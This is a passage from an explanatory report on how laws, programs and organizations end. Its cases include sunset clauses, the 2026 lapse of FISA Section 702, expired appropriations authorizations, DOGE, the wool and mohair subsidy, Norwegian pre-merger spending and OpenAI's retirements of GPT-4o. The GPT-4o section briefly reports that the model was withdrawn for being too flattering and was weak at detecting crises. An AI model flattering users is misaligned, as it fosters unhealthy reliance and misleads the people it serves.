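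Kysar shows that Congress did much the same in 2003. Centrist legislators insisted on limiting the tax cut to $350 billion, and Republicans met the limit by letting parts of the cut expire early. Official estimates encourage such early expiry dates. When she wrote, they were based on the assumption that a temporary tax cut would end on time, although most did not, but that any spending program costing more than $50 million a year would continue.

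Congress has also repeatedly renewed a group of smaller tax breaks, known as extenders, since the 1970s. One of these, the tax credit for research and development, was about thirty years old when Kysar wrote, and Congress had typically extended it for one year at a time, often after it had expired. Extenders sometimes end, but not often; of 21 temporary tax provisions due to expire in 2008, five did.

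Besides the misleading estimates, Kysar objects that each deadline brings the groups that benefit back to Congress, where legislators can collect their support again. Renewals also take up time that a new Congress might want for its own agenda. And people cannot plan around a law that may not exist next year, which is a particular problem for a credit meant to encourage long research projects.

In December 2010, Congress extended most of the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 for two years. At the next deadline, at the start of 2013, it made most of them permanent but let tax rates on the highest incomes go back up. President Barack Obama had wanted roughly that outcome. He could not have forced it on a Republican House if the cuts had been permanent, but with the cuts expiring, the House also wanted to avoid a tax increase for everyone. Much as in the worked example, most of the policy survived on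 changed terms.

Congress used an end date again in 2017, when it cut the corporate tax rate permanently but had most of the cuts for individuals expire at the end of 2025, which held down the official cost. If those cuts had expired, most taxpayers would have owed more from January 2026. On July 4, 2025, President Trump signed a law that made most of them permanent. The vice president had to break a tie in the Senate, and with margins so narrow, a few members could demand concessions for their votes. House Republicans from high-tax states got the limit on deductions for state and local taxes raised from $10,000 to $40,000 until 2030.

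Supporters of temporary laws argue that they make Congress face the full cost again at each renewal. Kysar had warned that Congress could escape this by changing the baseline, the assumed future against which it measures a bill's cost. In 2017 the tax cuts for individuals were set to expire, which lowered their estimated cost. In 2025 the Senate used a baseline in which those cuts continued, so extending them appeared to cost nothing. The Congressional Budget Office measured the 2025 act against existing law, under which the cuts would expire, and estimated that it would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. The act also created temporary deductions, including ones for tips and overtime pay, that expire after 2028.

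### The case for temporary laws

Gersen's defense of end dates starts from the reversion point. An end date changes when legislators have to make the effort, and what they know when they do. Just after an attack or a disaster, they know little and the public is frightened. It may be unrealistic to ask them to wait, but an end date at least makes them vote again once they know more. Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding in a similar way, arguing that Congress would have to debate the need for an army at least every two years and vote on it publicly.

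Gersen also doubts that temporary laws necessarily increase lobbying. A group should pay less for a benefit that lasts three years than for one that lasts indefinitely, so several small payments may not add up to more than one large one. But lower prices may bring in groups that could not otherwise afford to lobby, so he treats the overall effect as uncertain.

Much of the disagreement with Kysar is about whether legislators really reconsider a law at the deadline. Gersen cites laws that ended, including the assault weapons ban and the independent counsel law, which provided for outside prosecutors to investigate senior officials. Congress renewed the independent counsel law several times and then let it lapse. Congress also seriously debated renewing the Patriot Act, the surveillance and policing law that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. When many of its powers were about to expire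 at the end of 2005, Congress extended them for three months while it argued, and it renewed most of them in March 2006. But Gersen also reports that Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring, so legislators may ignore what they have learned even when a deadline makes them vote.

Oh (2015), in *The pivotal politics of temporary legislation*, considers sophisticated actors' expectations of renewal just as important as renewal itself. If everyone is sure a law will continue, companies will treat it as permanent and its supporters will see no need to offer concessions.

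Kysar and Gersen disagree less than their general positions suggest. Kysar recommends a presumption against temporary laws, but a weaker one for emergencies and experiments. Gersen would presume in favor of temporary laws when Congress is responding to a newly recognized risk. In these cases, legislators expect to know more by the time the law expires. When they set an expiration date to fit a tax cut under a spending limit, they have nothing in particular to learn by then, and they usually want the cut to continue.

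If better terms are the main benefit of a sunset clause, the length of the renewal matters a lot. When Texas renews an agency, it usually has to pass another bill twelve years later to keep it. The 2025 tax law, however, made most of the individual tax cuts permanent, so they will now stay as they are unless a majority votes to change them.

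## How an activity continues after its legal end

Supporters of an expiring law sometimes fail to renew it in time. The law then ends, but the work it authorized may continue because earlier permissions are still valid, the money comes from a different law, or the staff have taken their duties to another office.

### Surveillance after the repeal of Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. Congress enacted the section in 2008 and has repeatedly given it an end date. In 2024 it renewed the section for two years, and in April 2026 it passed two short extensions, the second of which ran to June 12.

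The main dispute was whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for messages Americans send to foreign targets, which the agencies also collect. Critics in both parties want that requirement. According to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), Congress seemed to be moving toward a three-year renewal without it. Then, in early June, President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the section while Pulte was his choice, and the House voted down a last short extension on June 11.

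The repeal took effect automatically the next day, but the surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) attributes this to a savings clause in the 2008 act, under which any "order, authorization, or directive" issued before the repeal "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration" of that document.

The clause matters because the program needs permission each year. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write annual certifications that set out the procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certifications in secret and can approve them for up to a year. The government then sends directives to the companies. The court never approves individual targets, of whom there were an estimated 349,823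 in 2025.

The court approved the latest certifications on March 17, 2026, about twelve weeks before the repeal, so they remain valid until March 17, 2027. The government can no longer obtain new certifications, but it can still act under the existing ones, and the repeal did not change the agencies' budgets or staff. If Congress does nothing before they expire, the government will generally have to get a court order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or works for one.

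### What the lapse changed

Supporters of the law had warned that the agencies would "go dark" without it. Lawyers who want a warrant requirement called this a myth in the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). They argued that a company has no reason to stop cooperating, because it faces fines of $250,000 a day or more if it defies a valid directive and keeps its protection from lawsuits if it obeys. They also had a precedent in the court's ruling that a directive issued under an earlier surveillance law still bound Yahoo after that law expired in February 2008.

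Michael Mukasey, attorney general at the time, and Jamil Jaffer drew the opposite lesson from 2008. In Roll Call's *Turning down the lights on US surveillance authorities* (2026), they recalled that companies unsure of their legal position cooperated less and resisted new targets until Congress passed a replacement law months later. They wrote that the government might well win in court, but that this would take months, and a terrorist plot could unfold in days.

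Both accounts of 2008 can be true, since a company may delay even if it is going to lose. But the government's position is stronger now, because Congress has since tightened the savings clause to expressly preserve the companies' protection from lawsuits, and the court typically has 30 days to rule on a challenge. Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on June 17, five days after the repeal, that companies were "so far" still cooperating (Reilly and Tiron, 2026, *World Cup, America 250 face new risk with spy law lapse*). The collection was still going on in July, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026), although no court had yet tested whether the savings clause worked as its supporters expected.

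It was also unclear whether the agencies could add new targets under the old certifications. Defense One's *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday* listed this among the immediate concerns. If the agencies could not, the surveillance would shrink as old targets changed their phones and accounts. The old certifications seem to allow new targets, because the court approves procedures and not individual targets.

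Demand Progress' *Memo* (2026), a campaign document for congressional offices, cited a lapse of several hours in April 2024, after which nobody publicly reported any lost intelligence. But a gap of a few hours overnight is weak evidence about a gap of nine months. Glenn Gerstell, the National Security Agency's former top lawyer, told Michigan Public that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that Congress had been irresponsible to accept any avoidable risk.

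Some authority ended sooner. The 2008 act also required the government to get an individual court order before spying on an American abroad. Mukasey and Jaffer pointed out that these orders last 90 days and that the government cannot renew them after the lapse, so the last would have run out by about September 10. They expected the government to return to older rules that let the attorney general approve such surveillance without a judge. The surveillance would then continue with less supervision than before the law expired. They also warned that nearly all the other privacy safeguards would end with the statute. This was too pessimistic, at least for existing directives, because the Congressional Research Service found that the statute's rules and the court's oversight still apply to them.

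### How long a savings clause lasts

Legislators write savings clauses for good reasons. Without one, the end of a licensing law might invalidate a builder's permit halfway through a project, or let someone escape punishment for breaking a law while it was in force. A general federal statute addresses the second problem by keeping penalties under a temporary law enforceable after the law expires.

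The drawback is that the work can continue after the law ends, until the last permission expires. Under the same clause, orders to spy on Americans abroad could last at most 90 days after the repeal, while the Section 702 certifications had nine months left. The date of the last approval matters as much as the maximum length. If the court had approved the certifications in July 2025, they would have run out about a month after the repeal. In both 2024 and 2026, it approved them only weeks before the law was due to expire. That may reflect the program's yearly schedule, but an agency that can renew its permissions just before a deadline can keep using them for nearly their full length afterward.

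Some savings clauses have no fixed time limit. When several surveillance powers associated with the Patriot Act expired in March 2020, a savings clause kept them available for any foreign intelligence investigation that had begun before then. These investigations can last for years, and only the investigators know how many are still open.

### Renewal after the deadline has passed

The savings clause also removed most of the pressure to act before the deadline. Legislators bargain over a sunset clause because the program will stop if they do nothing, but here the surveillance would continue until March if they did nothing in June. In April, Demand Progress had already urged members of Congress to hold out for reforms because the program would continue after the statute expired.

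Before the lapse, House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned that about 65 percent of the president's daily security briefing depended on the authority. A month after the lapse, Roll Call reported that Congress was in no rush and had moved on to other business. Each side was also attaching conditions that had little to do with surveillance. Democrats wanted an acceptable permanent director of national intelligence, and Trump said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress passed his election bill. Holding out for such demands is easier when the program keeps running.

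As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not renewed Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community. In November the attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA had asked Congress to restore it. Supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but as of November 18 negotiators had not decided whether to include it. More than 25 civil society groups opposed the plan because it would avoid a proper debate and a separate vote.

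The two sides disagree about timing because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the program and is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew it before then. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that Himes expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, who has long sought a warrant requirement, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. If the surveillance had stopped in June, the old Congress would have faced strong pressure to settle the matter. Instead, the savings clause put the practical deadline ten weeks into the new Congress.

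The public still cannot read the court order on which the surveillance depends. In April, Wyden agreed to a 45-day extension after the leaders of the Intelligence Committee promised to press for the order's release (Nextgov, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026). In September, the administration missed a legal deadline for declassifying the court's opinion (Baratta, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, 2026). The public knows the order's date, March 17, from a letter that Wyden read aloud on the Senate floor, and has to work out from that date when the surveillance must stop.

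The searches in dispute are also hard to count. According to the FBI's published figures, its searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But Demand Progress contends that the FBI used filtering tools that let it search without keeping the record of each search that the 2024 law requires. If so, the published figures are too low by an unknown amount.

### Spending after an authorization expires

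A federal program can also continue because the law that expired did not supply its money. An enabling law creates an agency or program and sets out its duties, often with no end date. Congress may also pass an authorization of appropriations, which gives guidance on how much money to provide and for which years. The money itself normally comes from a third law, an appropriation, which Congress usually passes for one year at a time.

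Suppose a 2010 law creates a dam inspection program and authorizes $50 million a year for it through 2015. In 2016 the inspectors still have their jobs and their legal powers, because only the authorization of appropriations had an end date. If Congress puts $60 million for the program into that year's appropriations act, the program can spend all of it. The appropriation is itself a law, and Congress does not need permission from an earlier Congress to pass it.

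House and Senate rules are meant to discourage appropriations that lack a current authorization, and may prevent members from considering them. But because these rules govern how Congress conducts its own business, each chamber can set them aside, and the chambers have often done so, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026).

The Congressional Budget Office, which analyzes the budget for Congress, counted 1,447 authorizations that had expired before the 2026 fiscal year began in October 2025. It linked 512 of them to $494 billion in appropriations for 2026. Another 308 were due to expire during that fiscal year.

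Some programs with the other 935 expired authorizations may still get money under a broader heading, and others may have ended. The budget office counts an appropriation only if it can clearly connect the appropriation's wording or accompanying documents to the expired authorization.

The number of expired authorizations has grown while the money linked to them has fallen slightly:

| Fiscal year | Expired authorizations | Number linked to funding | Funding linked to them |
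|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,264 | 491 | $516 billion |
| 2025 | 1,326 | 457 | $500 billion |
| 2026 | 1,447 | 512 | $494 billion |

The figures for the first two years come from the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* and the report's 2025 edition. Small changes from year to year may mean little, because analysts have to decide whether two overlapping authorizations count as one or two, and they combine many of the separate authorizations in large bills.

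In the Congressional Budget Office's 2024 count, 49 percent of the expired authorizations had expired at least ten years earlier, the oldest in 1980. Nearly two-thirds of the $516 billion total went to activities whose authorizations had expired more than a decade before. Just 24 laws accounted for $470 billion of the total.

Congress also does not treat the amount in an expired authorization as a limit on later spending. The expired authorizations that named a specific amount had allowed a combined $101 billion in the last year each was in effect. For 2024, Congress provided $395 billion for the same activities. Inflation and population growth explain some of this increase.

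### Why an expired authorization is a poor sign of waste

Critics call these "zombie programs". RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026) criticizes Congress for going years without deciding whether many of them are a good use of money, and for funding them inside spending packages thousands of pages long. The National Taxpayers Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes and spending, points to the Presidential Election Campaign Fund, which holds more than $400 million though no candidate has used it since 2016.

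The campaign fund deserves the criticism because its money is sitting idle, but it is not typical of the $494 billion, which Congress voted to provide for 2026 after the authorizations had expired. For many years the largest program on the list was medical care for veterans. Its authorization of appropriations expired in 1998, but hardly anyone in Congress wants to close veterans' hospitals. Congress can also set an end date without having any doubt about a program. Most of the $892 billion in specified authorizations due to expire during 2024 was for defense, which Congress has historically reauthorized every year.

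Congress may let an authorization lapse because the responsible committee is short of time, or because its members agree that the program should continue but disagree about changes to it. In either case, Congress can leave the enabling law alone and keep funding the program through annual appropriations. As critics point out, legislators who vote only on how much a program can spend this year may never ask whether its duties still make sense. The expiry date was meant to force that review, but it can't if ignoring it has no consequences.

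When only a program's authorization of appropriations expires, none of the five things stops. The program keeps its legal existence and powers under the enabling law, and it keeps its money, staff and work as long as Congress appropriates funds. Its practical end date is therefore the last day of its appropriation.

The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which distributed federal money to public radio and television stations, shows the difference between losing legal authorization and losing funding. Its authorization expired in 1996, but Congress kept funding it for almost thirty years. In 2025 Congress took back money it had already approved for the corporation, and in January 2026 the corporation voted to shut itself down.

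### DOGE after July 4, 2026

Staff and duties can also move elsewhere before an organization ends, or they may already belong to a body that isn't ending. Both happened with DOGE. Its temporary organization closed on July 4, 2026, but the permanent Service that contained it continued.

GAO's August 2026 audit describes how much authority lay outside the temporary organization. An official told the auditors that the Service's structure and powers come from executive orders. The order that created the temporary organization also moved the Service out of the White House budget office, made it a separate part of the president's executive office, and gave it the job of modernizing agencies' software and helping their computer systems exchange data.

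Three more orders in February 2025 assigned work to DOGE teams inside the agencies. Agency heads had to consult their team leads on plans for hiring permanent staff, work with the teams to review regulations that might be worth repealing, and consult them when deciding which contracts and grants to cut. Closing the temporary organization did not revoke these instructions. GAO found that the teams could still carry them out after July 4, but did not find that they were doing so.

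Most of the 206 people GAO identified had left the president's executive office by the end of January 2026, but they had not necessarily left the government. Some had come on loan from other agencies and could return to them. Others already held a second position elsewhere, and nine agencies gave GAO information about 64 such people.

The GAO auditors could not complete the count. Ten of the 25 agencies they asked for information had not provided it by late July. The president's executive office answered some questions but ignored requests for interviews, and the federal personnel office had not supplied employment data that would have helped GAO check its list. GAO also left out anyone who worked for a DOGE team at an agency without holding a position in the executive office. These people are the most likely to have blended into an agency's ordinary staff, so the number who stayed in government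 could be much higher than the audit's count.

In November 2025, Reuters reported that several prominent DOGE members were working in other government jobs. Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, was leading a new office to improve the design of government websites, and others had taken posts at the State Department and the health department. These cases show that some people moved, but not how many, or whether they continued DOGE's work in their new jobs.

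The best evidence that the project had already collapsed came from the same Reuters report. About eight months before DOGE's temporary organization was due to end, Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, said that DOGE no longer existed as a "centralized entity". His office had taken over many of its functions. Elon Musk, the project's public face, had left the government in May 2025.

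But five months after Kupor's remark, one of the Service's directors said it was growing. Kupor probably meant the central campaign to cut staff and spending, which had lost its most prominent leader and much of its work, while the director probably meant the office, which had gone back to technology work.

The July 4 date in the order had little effect on the campaign or the Service. Much of the campaign had ended or moved to the personnel office well before then. The temporary organization legally ceased to exist that day, but the order left the Service's authority, money and remaining staff in place.

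## Staff, clients and users who resist an ending

Few people had much to lose when DOGE's temporary organization closed, since most of its staff had already left and the U.S. DOGE Service continued. Closing an organization usually meets more resistance when it cuts off people's income or work, and those who would lose tend to be better organized than those who would gain.

### Why the losers organize better

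Suppose a subsidy takes $1 a year from each of 100 million taxpayers and gives $50,000 to each of 2,000 farms. The farms form an association with dues of $500 a year, so it has $1 million for lobbying. If this raises the subsidy's chance of surviving the year by 5 percentage points, the lobbying is worth $2,500 to each farm, five times the dues.

The taxpayers could match that $1 million with a cent each. It would be just as good an investment for them, because raising the chance of saving $1 by 5 percentage points is worth five cents. But nobody can collect a cent from each of 100 million people without spending far more than a cent on each of them. A taxpayer who doesn't contribute also saves the dollar if the others win.

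The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument in his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. A farmer, too, can try to let others pay for the lobbying, but among 2,000 farmers, many of them neighbors, the others can notice who hasn't joined.

The farms' loss is also more certain. Each farm knows when its last check will come and how much it will miss, while a taxpayer can't be sure of saving anything, because Congress may spend the money on something else. Government reorganizations have the same problem. According to *Problem indicators and territorial restructuring*, the benefits of merging local governments are uncertain and take years to appear, but the political damage is certain and immediate.

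The same arithmetic applies whether the program is a wasteful subsidy or a treatment for a rare disease, so how hard people fight an ending doesn't show whether it is justified.

### Advice for people who want to end a program

In *Policy Termination as a Political Process* (1976), the political scientist Eugene Bardach treated ending a policy as a special case of adopting one, in which the new policy is to end the old one. Opponents of the old policy need a winning coalition, as they would for any new law, but they face people who already have jobs, contracts and benefits to defend. Bardach thought an ending could come with a bang, as a single decision after a long fight, or with a whimper, as funding slowly ran out.

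He gave several reasons why people seldom try to end a program. Policymakers design most policies to last, and politicians dislike admitting a mistake. Even people who get nothing from a program may think it cruel to take it away from others who have arranged their lives around it. And whoever ends a program gets little reward for it.

Bardach thought a policy was more likely to end after a change of administration, after people had lost faith in the ideas behind it, or during a turbulent period, when they no longer expected things to stay the same. He thought it also helped to reduce the harm to those who would lose from the ending, or to plan for the ending when designing the policy, as legislators do with a sunset clause.

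Robert Behn's *How to Terminate a Public Policy* (1978) gives a dozen hints for the "would-be terminator". One of his main examples was Massachusetts, where Jerome Miller, the head of youth services, closed most of the state's reform schools in the early 1970s by moving the children elsewhere.

Several of Behn's hints are meant to keep a program's defenders from organizing. He advises against floating a trial balloon, because it warns the people who would lose before anyone else is paying attention. He also advises against compromise, because half a program still has staff and clients and can grow back. He recommends bringing in an outsider to run the agency, since an insider has colleagues to protect. He suggests avoiding a vote in the legislature, where members protect each other's programs, but without trespassing on powers the legislators regard as theirs.

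He also advised looking for allies beyond the people who already dislike the program. He recommended emphasizing the program's harm rather than its inefficiency, taking advantage of shifts in opinion that make the harm easier to see, and campaigning for a replacement instead of an ending. Finally, he suggested buying off the beneficiaries, accepting that costs will rise at first, and ending only what has to end.

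Behn based these hints on a small number of cases, so they are closer to a practitioner's advice than to tested findings. His advice also conflicts with Bardach's on whether to warn people. Behn advises keeping the plan quiet, but giving people time to prepare is one of the easiest ways to soften the loss, and they can't prepare if they don't know it's coming.

### The wool and mohair subsidy

During the Second World War and the Korean War, the United States imported half the wool it needed for military uniforms. Congress declared wool a strategic material and passed the National Wool Act of 1954, which paid farmers a percentage on top of what their wool sold for. The act also covered mohair, the fleece of the Angora goat, but stated no strategic purpose for it, according to Carol Canada's report for Congress, *Wool and Mohair Price Support* (2008).

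The Pentagon took wool off its list of strategic materials in 1960, but the wool program continued for another 35 years. GAO (1982) asked Congress to consider whether it should still pay to encourage wool production, and Congress did not act. GAO raised the question again in *Wool and Mohair Program* (1990). From 1981 through 1988, the government had spent $665 million on wool payments and $173 million on mohair payments, while annual wool production fell from 110 million pounds to 89 million. GAO did estimate that the payments had raised wool production by 18 percent between 1977 and 1983. It advised Congress to decide what the program was for if Congress wanted to keep it. Congress extended the program for five more years without deciding on a purpose.

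*End the Wool and Mohair Subsidy*, a 1993 recommendation from the Clinton administration's National Performance Review, put the cost at $923 million over fiscal years 1995 to 1999, or about $185 million a year. That is roughly 70 cents a year per American. About half the recipients got $100 or less. Most of these were hobbyists, though several thousand Native American families with small flocks depended on such payments. The top 0.3 percent of producers received about a quarter of the money, an average of $98,000 each. Only a small fraction of recipients therefore had a strong reason to lobby.

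Mohair ranchers had even more at stake. According to Texas Monthly, an Angora rancher got 85 percent of his gross income from subsidies in 1993, and Texas produced 90 percent of the country's mohair. In June 1993, the Senate refused to waive its budget rules for an amendment abolishing the program, and Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas voted with the program's defenders.

Less than four months later, on October 14, the Senate passed a separate bill to abolish the program. The House followed the next day, and President Bill Clinton signed it on November 1. Two of Bardach's conditions fit because there was a new administration and the military rationale had lost its force long ago. Publicity also helped. An account published by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, credits the journalist Jonathan Rauch and his book *Demosclerosis*, but the book came out in 1994, after the program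 was abolished. Rauch's 1991 article "The Golden Fleece", which the National Performance Review cited, is more likely to have had an influence.

In *Public Law 103-130* (1993), the U.S. Congress cut farmers' payments to 75 percent of the normal amount for 1994 and 50 percent for 1995, and set the National Wool Act to end on December 31, 1995. It also banned later payments for wool or mohair "under the authority of any law".

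The losses were large for the people who bore them. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Economic Impact of the Elimination of the Wool Act* (1999) compared forecasts with and without the program and estimated that wool and mohair producers lost about $722 million in income from 1994 through 1998. Keeping the program would have raised Texas's 1997 agricultural revenue by less than 0.5 percent. But in Rocksprings, a Texas town of 1,400 people that depended on mohair, ranchers sold their herds for slaughter or took second jobs. The number of Angora goats in the state halved in a few years, although mohair had also gone out of fashion.

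The ban on payments did not last, because one Congress cannot stop a later one from passing a new law. In October 1998, less than three years after the repeal took effect, a large spending act authorized interest-free loans of $2 a pound to mohair producers. Direct payments returned in 2000. They covered a single year, but an officer of the Texas Sheep and Goat Raisers' Association said he hoped to make the aid permanent, according to Reason's *Farm Forecast*. Congress largely did that in 2002 by adding wool and mohair to the farm bill, the law that renews most farm programs every few years.

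| Production year | Federal support |
|---|---|
| 1955–1993 | Payments under the National Wool Act |
| 1994 | 75 percent of the normal payment |
| 1995 | 50 percent of the normal payment |
| 1996–1998 | No direct payments, but mohair loans from October 1998 |
| 1999 | 20 cents a pound for wool, 40 cents for mohair |
| 2000 | 40 cents a pound for both, plus a supplement under a 2001 law |
| 2001 | None |
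| From 2002 | Loans, or payments when prices are low |

Since 2002, a farmer has been able to borrow a fixed amount per pound of wool or mohair and hand over the crop if it isn't worth enough to repay the loan. A farmer who doesn't borrow can instead collect a payment when the market price is low. *Farm Commodity Programs* (Carol Canada, 2005) gives the original loan rate for mohair as $4.20 a pound. A 2025 law raised it to $5.00 (USDA, 2025), and the higher rates apply through the 2031 crop (*Supplemental Disaster Assistance Programs, Marketing Assistance Loans, and Sugar Provisions*, Federal Register, 2026). In June 2026, the American Sheep Industry Association listed a payment of about 30 cents a pound for ungraded wool but none for most grades of better wool, because their prices were too high to qualify.

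The revived subsidy is much smaller than the old one. From 1990 through 1993, wool payments averaged $122 million a year and mohair payments more than $50 million. In 2008 USDA expected to spend $7 million a year on both, about 4 percent as much. Mohair farmers received $750,000 in 2010 and nothing in many other years. Congress restored the subsidy within a few years of abolishing it, but most of the saving lasted. The ranchers' associations had outlived the subsidy and could ask for it again, and a small program hidden in a large farm bill was easier to win than the old one would have been.

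### Norwegian municipalities that spent before a merger

Officials who can't prevent their organization from ending may still try to get what they can out of it first. In the 2010s, Norway's government set out to merge municipalities into fewer, larger ones, which meant some councils might be abolished. In *How Government Agencies React to Termination Threats* (2019), Askim, Blom-Hansen and colleagues found that threatened municipalities increased their spending at the last minute, which the paper calls hoarding.

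A planned merger makes such spending cheaper for a municipality because its neighbor's residents will share the debt. Suppose a municipality of 5,000 people expects to merge with a neighbor of 20,000 and borrows 50 million kroner for a swimming pool. On its own, it would owe 10,000 kroner per resident. After the merger, 25,000 people share the debt and each owes 2,000. If the neighbor's council reasons the same way, both municipalities borrow more than they would have if they had stayed separate.

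*Local government amalgamations and pre-merger overspending* (Askim, Houlberg and Klausen, 2025) compared municipalities that merged with those that did not, before and after the reform became law, and again found overspending. *Fiscal easing in local governments facing potential merger* reports that even councils that saw a merger as only a possibility loosened their budgets. National governments sometimes limit borrowing and spending before a merger, but these limits don't always work.

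This spending mattered even if it saved no municipality, because a council that ceases to exist in January can leave its successor with a half-built pool, a loan to repay and several signed contracts to honor. Any long period between the announcement of an ending and the ending itself gives the people in charge a chance to make such commitments.

### The two retirements of GPT-4o

OpenAI released the AI model GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default in ChatGPT. On August 7, 2025, it launched a successor, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Complaints spread within hours. Some users had built their work around the model, and others said they had lost a friend. In a Reddit post that got 10,000 upvotes, one user described how GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

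Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within three days to bring the model back and called its sudden removal "a mistake". Paying users could soon choose it again.

But users who selected GPT-4o did not always get it. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had picked. Many of GPT-4o's admirers valued it for those conversations, so they had partly lost the model even though they could still select it.

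On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and this time it did. The company said it had restored the model earlier because some users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth, and that it had since improved the personality of newer models. It also reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the model's popularity among people who could use it, because users of the free version could no longer select it. Platformer had put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million the previous August, and 0.1 percent of that is 700,000 people.

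In February, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's ordinary menu. Business and education customers could keep using it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). Developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface, where the company had announced no changes "at this time".

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reports that on February 17 OpenAI also withdrew the version of GPT-4o in its programming interface that tracked the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still on offer dated from November 2024, so users who switched to the interface would have found an older GPT-4o than the one they were used to.

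### Who defended the model

The protesters posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts with that hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked the reasons people gave. About 13 percent of the posts showed practical dependence, such as a business that relied on the model for creative work, and 27 percent showed emotional attachment. About 6 percent showed both.

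Those percentages describe a campaign, not ChatGPT's users in general. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and nearly 60 percent of the posts fit none of the study's categories. Lai also compared posts by how strongly they objected to losing the choice of model. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 percent also made demands about users' rights, compared with 15 percent of posts that objected mildly or not at all. Lai treats this as suggestive because 31 posts is very few.

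Wu's study, published in August 2026, covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 27,560 posts that demanded something specific, 46 percent wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42 percent wanted access to GPT-4o restored or kept. Another 12 percent asked for a fair transition, such as longer notice or an adequate replacement. Only 1 percent asked for compensation. (A post could make more than one demand.)

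An AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into these categories. Wu had so far checked the coding of people's reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, but not the coding of their demands. The broad pattern is believable, but small differences, such as 46 versus 42 percent, don't mean much.

### Obstacles, or people with a fair complaint?

These users can be seen as an obstacle to a justified ending. A small, intense group made OpenAI reverse a decision about a product with hundreds of millions of users. There were also safety reasons to retire GPT-4o. OpenAI had withdrawn an update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and the company said GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. An OpenAI employee wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon.

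Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested some of this by running scripted emotional conversations with GPT-4o and two newer models and having an AI system score the replies. GPT-4o was worse at noticing a crisis. In the early turns of a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, it scored 3.6 out of 10 for crisis detection, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. If real conversations went the same way, every extra month that GPT-4o stayed available put some people at risk. Those people could not organize against keeping it, because none of them knew in advance that they would be harmed.

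The same experiment gives the protesters some support. GPT-4o was better than GPT-5-mini at avoiding advice it shouldn't give, so the newer model was not safer in every way. The three models scored about the same for empathy, which Keeman and Keeman take as evidence against the claim that newer models had become less empathetic. But each test conversation lasted only ten turns, and many users were defending habits and ways of working built up over months. The tests also didn't include GPT-5.2, the model that most ChatGPT users had moved to by January 2026.

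The complaint about short notice is even stronger. People had paid for a service and built work around one of its models, then lost that model overnight in August 2025. OpenAI's chief executive agreed that this was wrong. Platformer argued that users should get at least several months to move to another model, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm. In February 2026 they got 15 days, although the August removal had given them some warning.

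Users can have a right to notice without having a right to keep the model forever, and the two retirements suggest that the difference matters in practice. Posting on #keep4o peaked around the February retirement, but OpenAI did not reverse the decision. By then it had announced a date, adjusted the replacements and left another route open for developers, much as Bardach advises on cushioning. The surprise removal in August was closer to Behn's method, and it failed within days. Notice does not fully explain the different outcomes, because fewer people were using GPT-4o by February and OpenAI may have been more determined.

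A sudden shutdown may also work less well for software than it did for reform schools. Miller's opponents would have had to bring the children back to buildings he had emptied. OpenAI still had GPT-4o and could switch it on again, so protests after the shutdown could still bring it back.

People defended GPT-4o because they liked it or depended on it, and this did not require the model to want to survive. A company that trains a model to be warm and agreeable is likely to create such defenders without meaning to. It can manage their resistance when it retires a model on a schedule and can plan how to move users to a replacement. If it had to stop a popular model at once because the model was dangerous, the same people would lose their work and their companion overnight, and many of them would want it switched back on.

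## Endings that depend on finishing a task

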